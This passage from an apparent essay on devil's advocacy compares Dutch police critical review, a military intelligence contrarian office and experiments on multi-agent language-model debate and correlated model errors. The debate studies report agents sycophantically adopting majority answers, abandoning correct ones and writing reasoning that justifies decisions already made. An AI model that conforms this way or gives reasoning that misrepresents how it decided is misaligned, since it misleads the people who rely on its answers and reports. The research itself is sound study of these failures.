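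Earlier studies were very small. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three all used a shared version of the matrix. Every group showed some bias towards its first hypothesis, but the bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence that the matrix didn't make up for a lack of real disagreement.

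### Sincerity, social pressure and evidence among AI agents

Authentic dissent is valuable partly because the disagreement itself is evidence that a finding may be wrong, and this applies equally to AI agents. In the earlier example, the investigator and checker are each right 80 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. They disagree in 16 cases out of 100, and the investigator is wrong in half of those. Unprompted disagreement therefore raises the chance that a finding is wrong from 20 to 50 per cent, before anybody considers the checker's reasons. A critic whose prompt requires an objection will object in all 100 cases, so the chance stays at 20 per cent until someone judges the content of the objection. The closest AI equivalent of a sincere dissenter is an agent that worked alone and reached a different conclusion.

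But information can't explain the whole effect in people. In Nemeth's work, a devil's advocate who believed her own arguments gave participants the same evidence of conviction as an authentic dissenter, but she still failed to stimulate their thinking. The rest of the effect seems to depend on how people treat someone acting under instructions. Language models learn from human writing and might react similarly, which experiments with role-played dissent can test. A designer can also pass on the objection without mentioning that a prompt required it, whereas committee members usually know who was appointed to dissent.

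Findings about social pressure apply less well to AI agents. A person who contradicts colleagues risks their dislike, so persistence is a sign of conviction. An AI agent loses nothing by repeating an objection, so the repetition is no further evidence of a strong case. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, can free the others from the pressure to conform. AI agents have no reputation to protect, but Batra and colleagues found that their errors converge as they read one another's answers, so a designer can't assume they are immune to a majority. Software can at least keep agents apart until each has recorded its answer.

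Of the ways disagreement helps, bringing out new evidence has the clearest counterpart among AI agents. The students choosing a pilot had to recall facts from memory, and they mentioned 79 per cent of the facts that all of them knew but only 55 per cent of those that only one of them knew. Disagreement drew out more of these facts. AI agents that search separately can also end up with different documents, but software can copy every document into a common file without relying on any agent to mention it. The agents would then be like the 19 groups that had all the evidence and always chose correctly, provided the agents can handle that much material. The common file would still lack any document that only the warehouse owner has.

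## Internal contrarians in police and intelligence work

Experiments on assigned dissent usually follow a group through one short task, but some organisations have employed official critics for years. The Dutch police introduced theirs after a miscarriage of justice. In 2000, somebody killed a ten-year-old girl in a park in Schiedam and tried to kill an eleven-year-old boy. A man confessed to the police but withdrew his confession a day later, and in 2002 an appeal court sentenced him to 18 years. In 2004, another man turned out to be the killer. According to Salet's *Framing in criminal investigation* (2016), the detectives had become convinced they had the right man and ignored evidence that pointed elsewhere.

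An official evaluation in 2005 identified tunnel vision as one of the main causes. The police and the prosecution service adopted a reform programme that November, and in 2006 the police introduced *tegenspraak*, literally "contradiction", which researchers translate as critical review. A reviewer from outside the investigating team examines its decisions. The same programme told teams to write down rival scenarios, keep a log of their decisions and include exonerating evidence in the case file. Because the programme combined an internal red team with forced rival hypotheses, it is hard to tell what either contributed.

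### The rule and the practice

Nine years later, WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, published *Focus in de opsporing* (Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues, 2015), which examined how these measures worked in three of the ten Dutch police units and three of the ten prosecution offices. The researchers read the files of completed investigations, sat in on new ones and held 64 interviews and conversations.

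Officially, critical review is compulsory for deliberate killings and for serious sexual offences that cause great public concern, and optional for other complex or sensitive cases. The reviewer reads documents such as the decision log and the case file, then questions the team leader, who remains in charge of the investigation. In the review logs that Liedenbaum and colleagues saw, reviewers asked whether the team should treat someone as a suspect, who else might be involved and what other scenarios were possible.

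Only one of the three units had nearly every major investigation reviewed. It had a pool of forensic reviewers, specialist investigators and team leaders, and had arranged to exchange reviewers with a neighbouring unit when a case needed people with more distance from it. The other two used reviewers only in exceptional cases. One had reversed the national rule to "no review, unless", with no clear criterion for the exceptions, and a team leader there could not remember any review in the past year.

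The main reason was a shortage of people. Team leaders told the researchers that a reviewer would need to work on a case full time to know it properly, and one said the national scheme practically required a shadow team. Most of the people qualified to review were running investigations of their own, and one leader already had three. Some units replaced formal review with lighter checks, such as a fortnightly meeting at which team leaders questioned one another about their cases, but a participant admitted that this worked less well when all nine were busy.

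Reviewers also had little power. A team leader recalled that a senior coordinator refused to allow a review and that the reviewer then gave up. The defence lawyers at Outreau met similar refusals, but a reviewer, unlike an accused man, can give up without personal consequences.

Some leaders argued that formal review was no longer necessary because modern teams criticise themselves. Liedenbaum and colleagues doubted this because team members are close to the investigation and can be drawn into the same groupthink. One leader described a case in which the team left information about an alternative scenario out of the file because it seemed irrelevant, and the prosecution struggled in court. The leader thought a reviewer would have objected, but conceded that this was hindsight. Liedenbaum and colleagues recommended keeping review compulsory to some degree in major cases.

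### Distance and involvement

Salet and Terpstra's *Tegenspraak bij de politie* provides the most direct evidence on the reviews themselves. They analysed 26 reviews and interviewed representatives of the Dutch police forces. They found that reviewers face a basic dilemma between keeping their distance from the investigating team and being involved with it. The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Salet and Terpstra still recommended continuing critical review, even though it took up scarce police resources.

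A reviewer who attends the team's meetings and talks to its detectives learns more than one who relies on what the team has chosen to write down, but is also more likely to adopt the team's theory of the case.

The earlier formula for net gain, 16 × (1 − ρ) × (*s* − *u*), can express this trade-off. It assumes that investigator and challenger are each right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a distant reviewer's errors correlate with the team's at only 0.3, but the objections are so general that the team leader accepts half of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. The gain is about 2.2 cases per 100. If an involved reviewer can support each objection with details, so that the leader accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, this reviewer does better as long as the correlation stays below about 0.77. On these invented figures, involvement could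 be worthwhile even if it made the reviewer much less independent.

An AI critic can avoid part of the dilemma. A human reviewer learns a large file slowly, and the quickest way is to ask the team. An AI could read all of the evidence while software withheld the investigator's notes and draft conclusion. It would then know the case without having heard the investigator's theory, although it would still rely on the same record and perhaps the same underlying model as the investigator.

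How much detail a reviewer should examine is also disputed. Liedenbaum and colleagues answered the complaint about shadow teams by arguing that review should concentrate on the chosen lines of inquiry, the decisions behind them, and the team's leadership and culture. Such a review requires no deep knowledge of the file. Team leaders agreed in the unit that used review most often, and one did not want to hear from a reviewer that a witness still had three questions to answer. In one investigation, the reviewer and the leader agreed in advance not to go deeply into the substance of the case.

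This makes review affordable, but it limits which errors a reviewer can find. A reviewer who checks the main lines of an investigation can notice that the team has only one scenario, but someone has to read the interviews to notice that none of the accusers at Outreau remembered a suspect's cyst. An AI red team that sees only a summary of the investigation has the same limitation, with less justification, because having an AI read the underlying documents is far less expensive than having a detective do it.

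### What detectives learn from contrarians

Review could also work indirectly, by teaching detectives to question their own theories. *Facilitating Falsification* (Nieuwkamp, Maegherman and Bogaard, 2026) tested this with 63 police investigators who regularly worked with devil's advocacy, 76 who did not, and 88 laypeople. Everyone read a fictional investigation report and judged how likely the prime suspect was to be guilty. They then asked follow-up questions, received more information and judged again.

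Experience with devil's advocacy was not associated with greater efforts to falsify the case against the suspect. The experienced investigators showed a stronger preference for falsifying questions only when compared with laypeople, and they did not adjust their judgements of guilt any more than the others did. Across all participants, though, those who tried harder to falsify the case lowered their estimates of guilt more.

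None of the groups clearly showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, so experience with devil's advocates had little to correct. Maegherman and colleagues' test of competing hypotheses on law students had the same problem. Participants in the new experiment were also not randomly assigned to groups, and investigators who work with devil's advocates may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Most importantly, the participants worked alone on a report, with no reviewer questioning them. The results give no reason to expect the habit to spread from the reviewer to the detectives, but a reviewer might still help during a real investigation.

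An earlier experiment did find the bias in teams of police leaders. In *Investigating decision-making mechanisms and biases in Dutch criminal investigation teams*, Groenendaal and Helsloot observed ten such teams from five regional forces as they worked through a simulated investigation. The teams knew the danger of tunnel vision well and spent a lot of energy on it, much of it wasted in the researchers' view, but they still searched mainly for evidence that confirmed their theories. These teams led investigations rather than reviewing them, so the experiment shows how little knowing about the danger achieves when nobody is appointed to act on it.

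The warnings had drawbacks in real investigations too. Detectives and prosecutors told Liedenbaum and colleagues that decisions had become slow and that teams sometimes kept an investigation very broad just to avoid "the wrong tunnel". Detectives are also short of time for other work, and *Slimmere opsporing* (Helsloot, 2022) notes that many criminal cases are shelved.

One of the four investigations that Salet observed shows why a narrow focus can be reasonable. A man with a gunshot wound said that somebody in a car had shot him in the street. A community police officer suspected the victim's son, and a witness had seen a boy running away. The team tapped the son's telephone but soon turned to the theory that the victim was lying and had been in a dispute at home, perhaps over drugs. Neighbours had heard a bang and seen men run out of his house, and one had noted a licence plate. After the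 police arrested three men, the victim admitted that one of them had shot him indoors.

A reviewer who insisted on pursuing the son would have slowed the team down. But in Salet's account, the leaders wrote out their rival scenarios, including the son and an unknown attacker, only after they thought they had found the three men. If the favoured theory had been wrong, the list would have come late. An AI investigator can limit both the delay and the risk of considering alternatives too late by writing its rival hypotheses before its first search and giving the weaker ones a small, fixed budget.

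### Critics by invitation

The prosecution offices hardly used critical review. Prosecutors found it too demanding and hard to organise. They preferred the reflection chamber, a meeting at which a prosecutor presents a difficult decision to colleagues not directly involved in the case. It has a chair, rules of procedure and a written record. Prosecutors found it less threatening than a reviewer. One said that somebody always ends up playing devil's advocate and that the discussion brings up points the prosecutor had missed.

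Liedenbaum and colleagues warned, though, that the arrangement depends on prosecutors asking for the meeting. A prosecutor torn between two decisions will probably ask, but one with tunnel vision feels no doubt and sees no reason to. They wanted a specialist in quality standards within each office to challenge colleagues who kept their cases to themselves. An AI system that calls its red team only when the investigator reports low confidence would have the same gap, because it would release confident mistakes without review. A designer should therefore also send some confident findings for review at random.

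Nobody had settled what a prosecutor must do with the chamber's advice. Liedenbaum and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lindeman, who asked whether a prosecutor who rejects a recommendation ever has to report back. A right to a reply would create that duty, and it takes far fewer resources than a shadow team.

### A permanent office in military intelligence

The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Claver, who holds the post, describes the office in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*. The office is a small, autonomous team that has full access to information and reports directly to the service's director. At first it reviewed dozens of finished intelligence products a year, sometimes introducing competing hypotheses or writing a contrary analysis. The team discusses its reports with the analysts concerned.

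This critic has better access to evidence and a more powerful audience than a police reviewer has. It can also agree with the analysts, since its task is to test an assessment's logic rather than to prove the assessment wrong. Its objections should therefore be more informative than those of a critic who must always object. Claver presents the office's work as authentic dissent based on thorough investigation, although the service still appoints and pays its members to criticise.

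This office also faced the dilemma of distance and involvement. When it began to assess the organisation as well as its products, some departments saw it as a tool of management rather than a check by colleagues. Claver also warns of "contrarian fatigue" and credits steady support from senior leaders for the office's survival. The office later found it harder to keep access to the service's data systems. As analysts came to rely on automated processing, reading their assessments was no longer enough, so the office began to examine the data, models and algorithms behind them.

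The office has also examined how far the service's products depended on information from foreign allies, a check that few designs for AI red teams include. Two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from one original source, and a critic who tests only the reasoning will not notice. An AI system could trace each document in the shared record to its origin and count documents with the same origin only once.

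Claver gives no figures on how many assessments the office corrected or how many sound ones it weakened. His account shows that such an office can last and adapt, but he has an interest in presenting it well. An office's survival also doesn't prove that it works. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate office after the surprise attack of 1973, and the country was surprised again in October 2023. Such an office can fail because the critics miss the danger or because nobody has to act on their objections. In the second case, only a duty to respond would help.

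### Opposing parties fail too

*Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust* (Brants and Field, 2016) compares Dutch criminal justice with that of England and Wales and finds wrongful convictions in both. It argues that each system trusts particular people and fails when they do not act as it assumes. The Schiedam case therefore does not by itself show that the Netherlands needed a stronger opposing party rather than an internal critic.

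Dutch courts rely on a thorough investigation under an impartial prosecutor, a complete file with evidence for and against guilt, and a judge who actively questions it. English courts rely on a defence that gathers its own evidence and challenges prosecution witnesses at trial. If the defence lacks the money, skill or will to investigate, the jury hears only the prosecution's research and a few objections to it. People working within each tradition find its weakness hard to recognise because they regard the arrangement as a strength. Brants and Field argue that even reforms made after a wrongful conviction stay within the tradition. Critical review fits this pattern because it added a critic inside the Dutch investigation.

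Brants and Field judge English and Dutch procedure against scientific practice, in which researchers move back and forth between theory and data while others dispute their conclusions. English procedure includes this dispute, but the judge and jury arrive after the investigation has finished, so nobody neutral can order a new inquiry to test a hypothesis. Dutch procedure has an official who can, but may have nobody to propose a different hypothesis. Brants and Field cite Zupancic, who argued that the easiest course for any investigator is to keep one theory and change the direction of the search as little as possible. This resembles the incentive problem in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

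They see the defence lawyer as perhaps the person best placed to suggest another explanation, because the lawyer is an outsider who never shared the original suspicion. But Dutch defence lawyers traditionally offer a different reading of evidence that the authorities have already collected. These lawyers have a stake and a client, yet they work from the shared record much as an internal red team does. In practice, internal and outside challengers differ partly in their access to evidence and in who has to listen to them.

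| Challenger | When it enters | Evidence it works from | Who receives the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police reviewer | During major investigations, though many units skip it | Decision log and case file | The team leader |
| Reflection chamber | When a prosecutor asks | The case as the prosecutor presents it | The same prosecutor |
| Military devil's advocate | Originally after analysts finished a product | Full access to the service's information | The analysts and the director |
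| English defence | Before and during the trial | The prosecution's evidence and whatever the defence can find | The court |

Only the English defence can take its objection to somebody independent of the people it criticises and, when it has the money, obtain its own evidence. Brants and Field's comparison identifies the conditions on which an opposing party's value depends, but does not show how often each system convicts innocent people. An AI system that merely allows an affected person to object would not meet those conditions.

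### Effects that nobody has measured

None of this fieldwork shows whether internal contrarians prevent wrong findings, as Liedenbaum and colleagues acknowledge. No one had measured tunnel vision before the reforms, and the researchers could not create a control group. They also could not know whether a finding was correct, because an error is certain only when it emerges that an innocent person went to prison, preferably through someone else's final conviction for the same crime. That took years in the Schiedam case, and if the real culprit is never identified, the error may never come to light.

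Comparing the unit that reviewed nearly everything with the other two would not solve this, because the units differed in workload, staff and methods. In a unit that reserves reviewers for its most vulnerable cases, reviewed investigations might go wrong more often than the rest even if every review helped.

Wrong findings may also be too rare for small samples to show whether review reduces them. If 2 per cent of major investigations settled on the wrong person and review halved that share, researchers would need about 2,300 reviewed cases and as many unreviewed ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A sample of 26 reviews would have a 59 per cent chance of containing no wrong findings if review did nothing, and a 77 per cent chance if it halved the errors. Salet and Terpstra could see that reviews changed investigations, but no study of that size could establish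 that the changes made the findings more accurate.

Because reviewers are scarce, a unit that cannot review every case could choose cases by lottery and use the rest as a control group. It could then compare how many alternative scenarios the teams with and without a reviewer actually investigated. To measure accuracy, researchers could give reviewers old files in which the real offender is now known, cut off at the day before the first arrest. They would include cases the original investigators got right and cases they got wrong, then count both the errors that reviewers found and the correct theories that they attacked. The reviewers must not recognise the cases, which is especially hard to ensure with an AI reviewer because its training data may include news reports of how they ended.

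## Experiments with several AI agents on the same question

AI researchers can put the same questions to a system under several arrangements and check every answer against a key, whereas nobody can rerun a murder investigation to see whether a reviewer changes the result. In most of these experiments, all the agents try to find the right answer and nobody assigns them a side. The results bear on two hopes behind internal challenge, that agents will correct one another's mistakes and that different models will make different ones.

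### The debate protocol and its controls

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Each agent first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In every later round, each agent receives the question, along with its own and the other agents' previous responses, and writes a new answer. If two of three agents blamed arson for the warehouse fire and one blamed the wiring, all three would read one another's explanations and then answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this method with a prompt that tells each agent to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and to examine all the solutions, including its own.

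Three agents that each answer three times make nine calls to the model. Comparing them with one agent that answers once doesn't show whether an improvement comes from the debate or from the extra calls, because a single model also improves when it answers a question several times separately and takes its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. *PACE* illustrates the problem with results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read anything from one another, 74.7 per cent. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but 3.2 points less accurate than the vote without debate.

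Debate also costs more than the number of calls suggests, since every agent has to read what the others wrote. *PACE* works out how many separate answers would use the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If *K* agents answer in *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the equivalent number of separate answers is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. At *r* = 0.5, three agents over three rounds cost as much as 15 separate answers, and ten agents cost as much as 120. In the nine published studies that *PACE* re-examined, 123 comparisons showed a multi-agent system beating a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also answer repeatedly.

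A fair test therefore needs a control in which agents do comparable work without reading one another's answers. One option is a vote among separate answers. A closer match is solitary reflection, in which the same agents reconsider their own answers for the same number of rounds, so that the only difference is whether they read their peers' answers.

### Copies that come to agree

Batra and colleagues compared debate with solitary reflection on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Each group consisted of three copies of the same model. They used three small models with 8 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

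| Model | Accuracy gain from debate over a vote on the first answers | Increase in unanimous wrong answers over solitary reflection | Groups split two to one that became unanimous for the original majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 points | 3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 points (may be chance) | 7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.2 points | 3.6 points | 83% |

Accuracy barely rose after debate, from 88.0 to 89.2 per cent for Qwen and from 77.3 to 77.8 per cent for Llama. Many first-round responses had no readable answer, and counting them as errors in the vote would have made the gain from debate look like about three percentage points.

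Qwen groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer on 9.8 per cent of questions after debate, compared with 6.6 per cent after solitary reflection. For Llama groups, the figures were 19.2 and 11.8 per cent.

These figures are a problem for a system that treats disagreement among its agents as a warning. After debate, the Qwen groups were wrong on 10.8 per cent of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8 per cent, so about nine in ten errors came with no disagreement. When the Qwen agents reflected alone instead, accuracy was about the same, but they would still have disagreed on roughly two fifths of the errors.

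Debate mostly strengthened support for the answer that was already ahead. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups that debated unanimously settled on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time. Without communication, this happened 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

Batra and colleagues also let debates run for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where the agents had disagreed at first, 94 to 99 per cent of debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36 per cent of reflecting groups. The effective number of independent voters was only 1.02 to 1.07 for three debating agents, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents.

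To test when an agent changes its mind, the researchers also made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers during debate, 65.4 per cent already gave the answer they would later argue for. In solitary reflection, the figure was 22.3 per cent. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a decision the agent had already reached. This weakens the case for counting an investigator's written reply as proof that it considered an objection, and is a good reason to have something else judge the reply.

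However, the agents were influenced by their peers' reasoning as well as by how many peers agreed. When Batra and colleagues separated a peer's reasoning from its stated answer, the reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the peer's influence on Qwen. Agents also gave more weight to a peer with a strong track record than to one with a professor's title, so it may help to tell them how accurate each source has been.

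### Three ways for a debate to fail

Larger groups of copies did worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, in teams of ten copies of one model. The teams answered in three rounds, with each agent reading what the other nine wrote. The tests were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, formal logic and accounting. In one control, agents revised their answers alone. In another, they read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

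| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solitary revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
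| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Solitary revision scored higher than debate in all six rows, although chance could explain the two Llama differences. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Debate more than doubled Qwen's arithmetic score compared with a single answer, but agents that never read a peer's work on the problem gained as much or more, so the improvement came from answering again and voting.

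Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways the debates failed. One is sycophantic conformity, in which agents drop their own reasoning and adopt the most common answer. Qwen agents did this 85.5 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice test, and 77.2 per cent of the time even when each read only two peers. Making the first answers more varied did not clearly raise the final level of agreement or disagreement.

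In contextual fragility, the extra text disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral agents with the right answer to an arithmetic problem gave it up 70 per cent of the time after reading what their peers wrote. Some of these losses may have occurred because answers were cut off, since the agents could write only 350 tokens per turn. On the multiple-choice test, the same limit cut off so many of Ministral's answers that 82.2 per cent were invalid, until the researchers raised it to 1,024.

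Consensus collapse occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the team votes for a wrong one. After debate, at least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but the team's answer was right on only 20.7 per cent. On the problems that Ministral teams solved when agents revised their answers alone but not when they debated, 56 per cent of the debating teams had started with a correct majority.

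An agent that is right less often than its group does well to follow the majority, so calling it "sycophantic" is harsh. On the multiple-choice test, debating Qwen agents corrected 18.9 per cent of their wrong answers in a round and changed 12.9 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. *PACE* shows that, if both rates stay constant, these changes cancel out when accuracy equals the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is 18.9 / (18.9 + 12.9), or 59 per cent. Agents below that level improve with another round and agents above it get worse. The Qwen agents finished the debate at 59.9 per cent, so more rounds would probably not have helped.

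The agents' stated confidence also did little to identify a correct minority. After the debate, Qwen agents said they were 95 per cent sure on average, and those with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones. When agents revised their answers alone, the gap was still only 4.2 points.

### When debate helped

Other experiments found gains from debate. Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed, and compared each group's vote before and after debate on three tests. Debate improved nine of the thirty results. It helped six groups on school arithmetic, probably because an agent can check a calculation line by line, but none on common-sense questions. The group with one agent from each model improved from 86.8 to 90.2 per cent on arithmetic, but GPT-4o-mini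 alone scored 93.2 per cent, so the group would have done better to let its best member answer. Debate also used more model calls than the vote.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which the majority is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. Debate improves on a majority vote by recovering some of these answers and, occasionally, by finding a right answer that no agent had at first. It does worse when it overturns correct majorities, and it has little to gain when headroom is small. Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and at least one agent is right on 8 of the other 20. If debate recovers 4 of those 8, finds one entirely new answer and spoils 2 of the 80, the group gains 3 questions.

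The researchers tested this on groups of four agents built from two small open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. To get variety from a single model, they made copies with random noise added to the parameters, then chose copies that answered different questions correctly. Averaged over four groups and five tests, a vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.1 per cent of the time. Adding a final judge without debate gave 76.5 per cent, and two or three rounds of debate followed by the judge gave about 78.4 per cent, so the debate itself added about two percentage points.

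Zhao and colleagues also compared debate among ordinary copies with a vote among twenty separate answers. Averaged over eight tests, debate scored 3.2 points higher for one model and 1.9 points higher for the other. Most of the larger lead comes from one test of only 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50 per cent and the vote 30. On the other seven tests, the average lead for that model is 0.8 points.

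A recoverable answer is useful only if the agents can recognise it. To test whether they can, Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the two versions in length. Agents leaned further towards the right answer after reading the correct reasoning, for both models and on both tests. So even small models can to some extent tell a sound argument from an unsound one. The earlier formula for a challenger's net gain requires a decider to have this ability.

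Debate can also eliminate correct answers. On one set of 300 questions, at least one of four Qwen agents gave the right answer at first 84.0 per cent of the time, and their vote was right 72.3 per cent of the time. After five rounds of debate, both figures were 76.3 per cent. Debate had closed about a third of the gap by improving the vote and the rest by eliminating correct answers, which left no group with a correct minority. Software should therefore keep the first-round answers so that a human or another checker can review them.

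*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that preserves disagreement. Two different models judge whether an AI-written response contains an error, and they debate only if their first judgements differ, so their disagreement is close to authentic dissent. Each model is instructed to supply missing evidence and concede points the other has right, but they need not agree. Software checks that every quotation matches the source, and a judge model then decides.

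The models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which were about equally good at the task. Over ten runs, the debate beat the better of the two by 2.6 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 2.1 points when Llama was. The score is out of 100 and gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. The debate also beat repeated answers that used the same number of tokens. But GPT-4o-mini scored about 1.5 points lower with the much weaker Mistral Small as a partner than it did alone. When Chen and colleagues told agents to seek consensus instead, stronger agents tended to give up correct judgements to agree with weaker ones.

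Variety also helped in small models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared 23 of them and found that debating teams of different models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of copies overturned 42.9 per cent. Most of these corrections happened in the first exchange. But it also found that three agents debating for three rounds did no better than nine separate answers from one model, and used 3.4 times as many tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting in open-weight models, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

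*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes two studies that compared systems on equal budgets, with differing results. In one, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers at equal computing time, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. The same study tried four multi-step methods with an 8-billion-parameter model, and none did as well as one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. The other study gave every system the same number of reasoning tokens, and a single agent was the best or tied for the best. Systems of several agents caught up only when the researchers heavily corrupted the text the agents had to read. An investigator's record is often messy, so this exception may matter more in practice than on a clean test.

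Every agent in these experiments had the same evidence. *PACE* also describes a test in which each agent had only part of the evidence, like the students choosing a pilot in a hidden-profile experiment. Debate among these agents did better than a smaller pool of separate answers, but worse than a placebo in which the messages had mismatched content, and worse than guessing among the four options. *PACE* used one open-weight model, so a stronger one might combine the evidence better. The result supports giving agents the same file of documents.

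### Whether different models make different mistakes

An obvious way to improve on debate among copies is to use models from different companies. How much this helps depends on how often those models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

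When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A designer who chooses models from different companies may therefore still get two that are nearly the same.

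Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. On the smaller leaderboard, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points there.

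This could have two explanations. Developers may train their best models in similar ways on much the same text, so the models acquire the same misconceptions. Or better models may no longer make scattered mistakes, so the questions they still miss are mainly those with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found extreme examples of the second. On seven of more than 12,000 questions, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of the seven either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions were rare, and on the rest the models still shared wrong answers far more often than chance would produce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement depends on how attractive the wrong options are,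 so it compares each pair of models with what other models chose on the same question.

The distinction matters for the choice between internal and external challenge. A human opponent may also be misled if the evidence itself is misleading, but has a much better chance of noticing a mistake that comes from how companies train AI models.

Hossain and colleagues tried to separate question difficulty from other causes of shared errors. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose separately between pairs of responses. The three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models hardly changed the correlation among frontier models on this test. This is evidence against difficulty being the whole explanation, although the questions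 that mislead strong models may not be the ones weak models find hard. Whether models shared a provider made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

On a second test, about the safety of responses, the same three judges were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68.0 per cent of the time. This can happen when some cases mislead most of a panel.

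Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between strong and weak models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83 on the first test. The vote's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent of GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. On average, a frontier judge was right 89 per cent of the time and an open model 66 per cent. With a correlation of 0.07, the open model would correctly dispute about 6 of the frontier judge's 11 errors in every 100 answers, but it would also dispute about 29 right answers, so most of its objections would be wrong.

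### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions checked by legal experts. The models had no search tools. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while Gemini alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

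Manrique and colleagues give no chance figure to compare with the 87 per cent. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. If the 87 per cent is instead the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, chance would give 67 per cent on average for a question that only two models missed. The models certainly share errors, but the extent is harder to judge than it appears from the 87 per cent.

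They also conclude that majority voting does not help, which is too strong. The 15 models were right 74.6 per cent of the time on average, and the vote was almost ten points more accurate than that. It did better than all but the best four models. If errors had been independent, a majority of models this accurate would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, so shared mistakes lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 points. Voting was a reasonable choice only for somebody who did not know which model was best.

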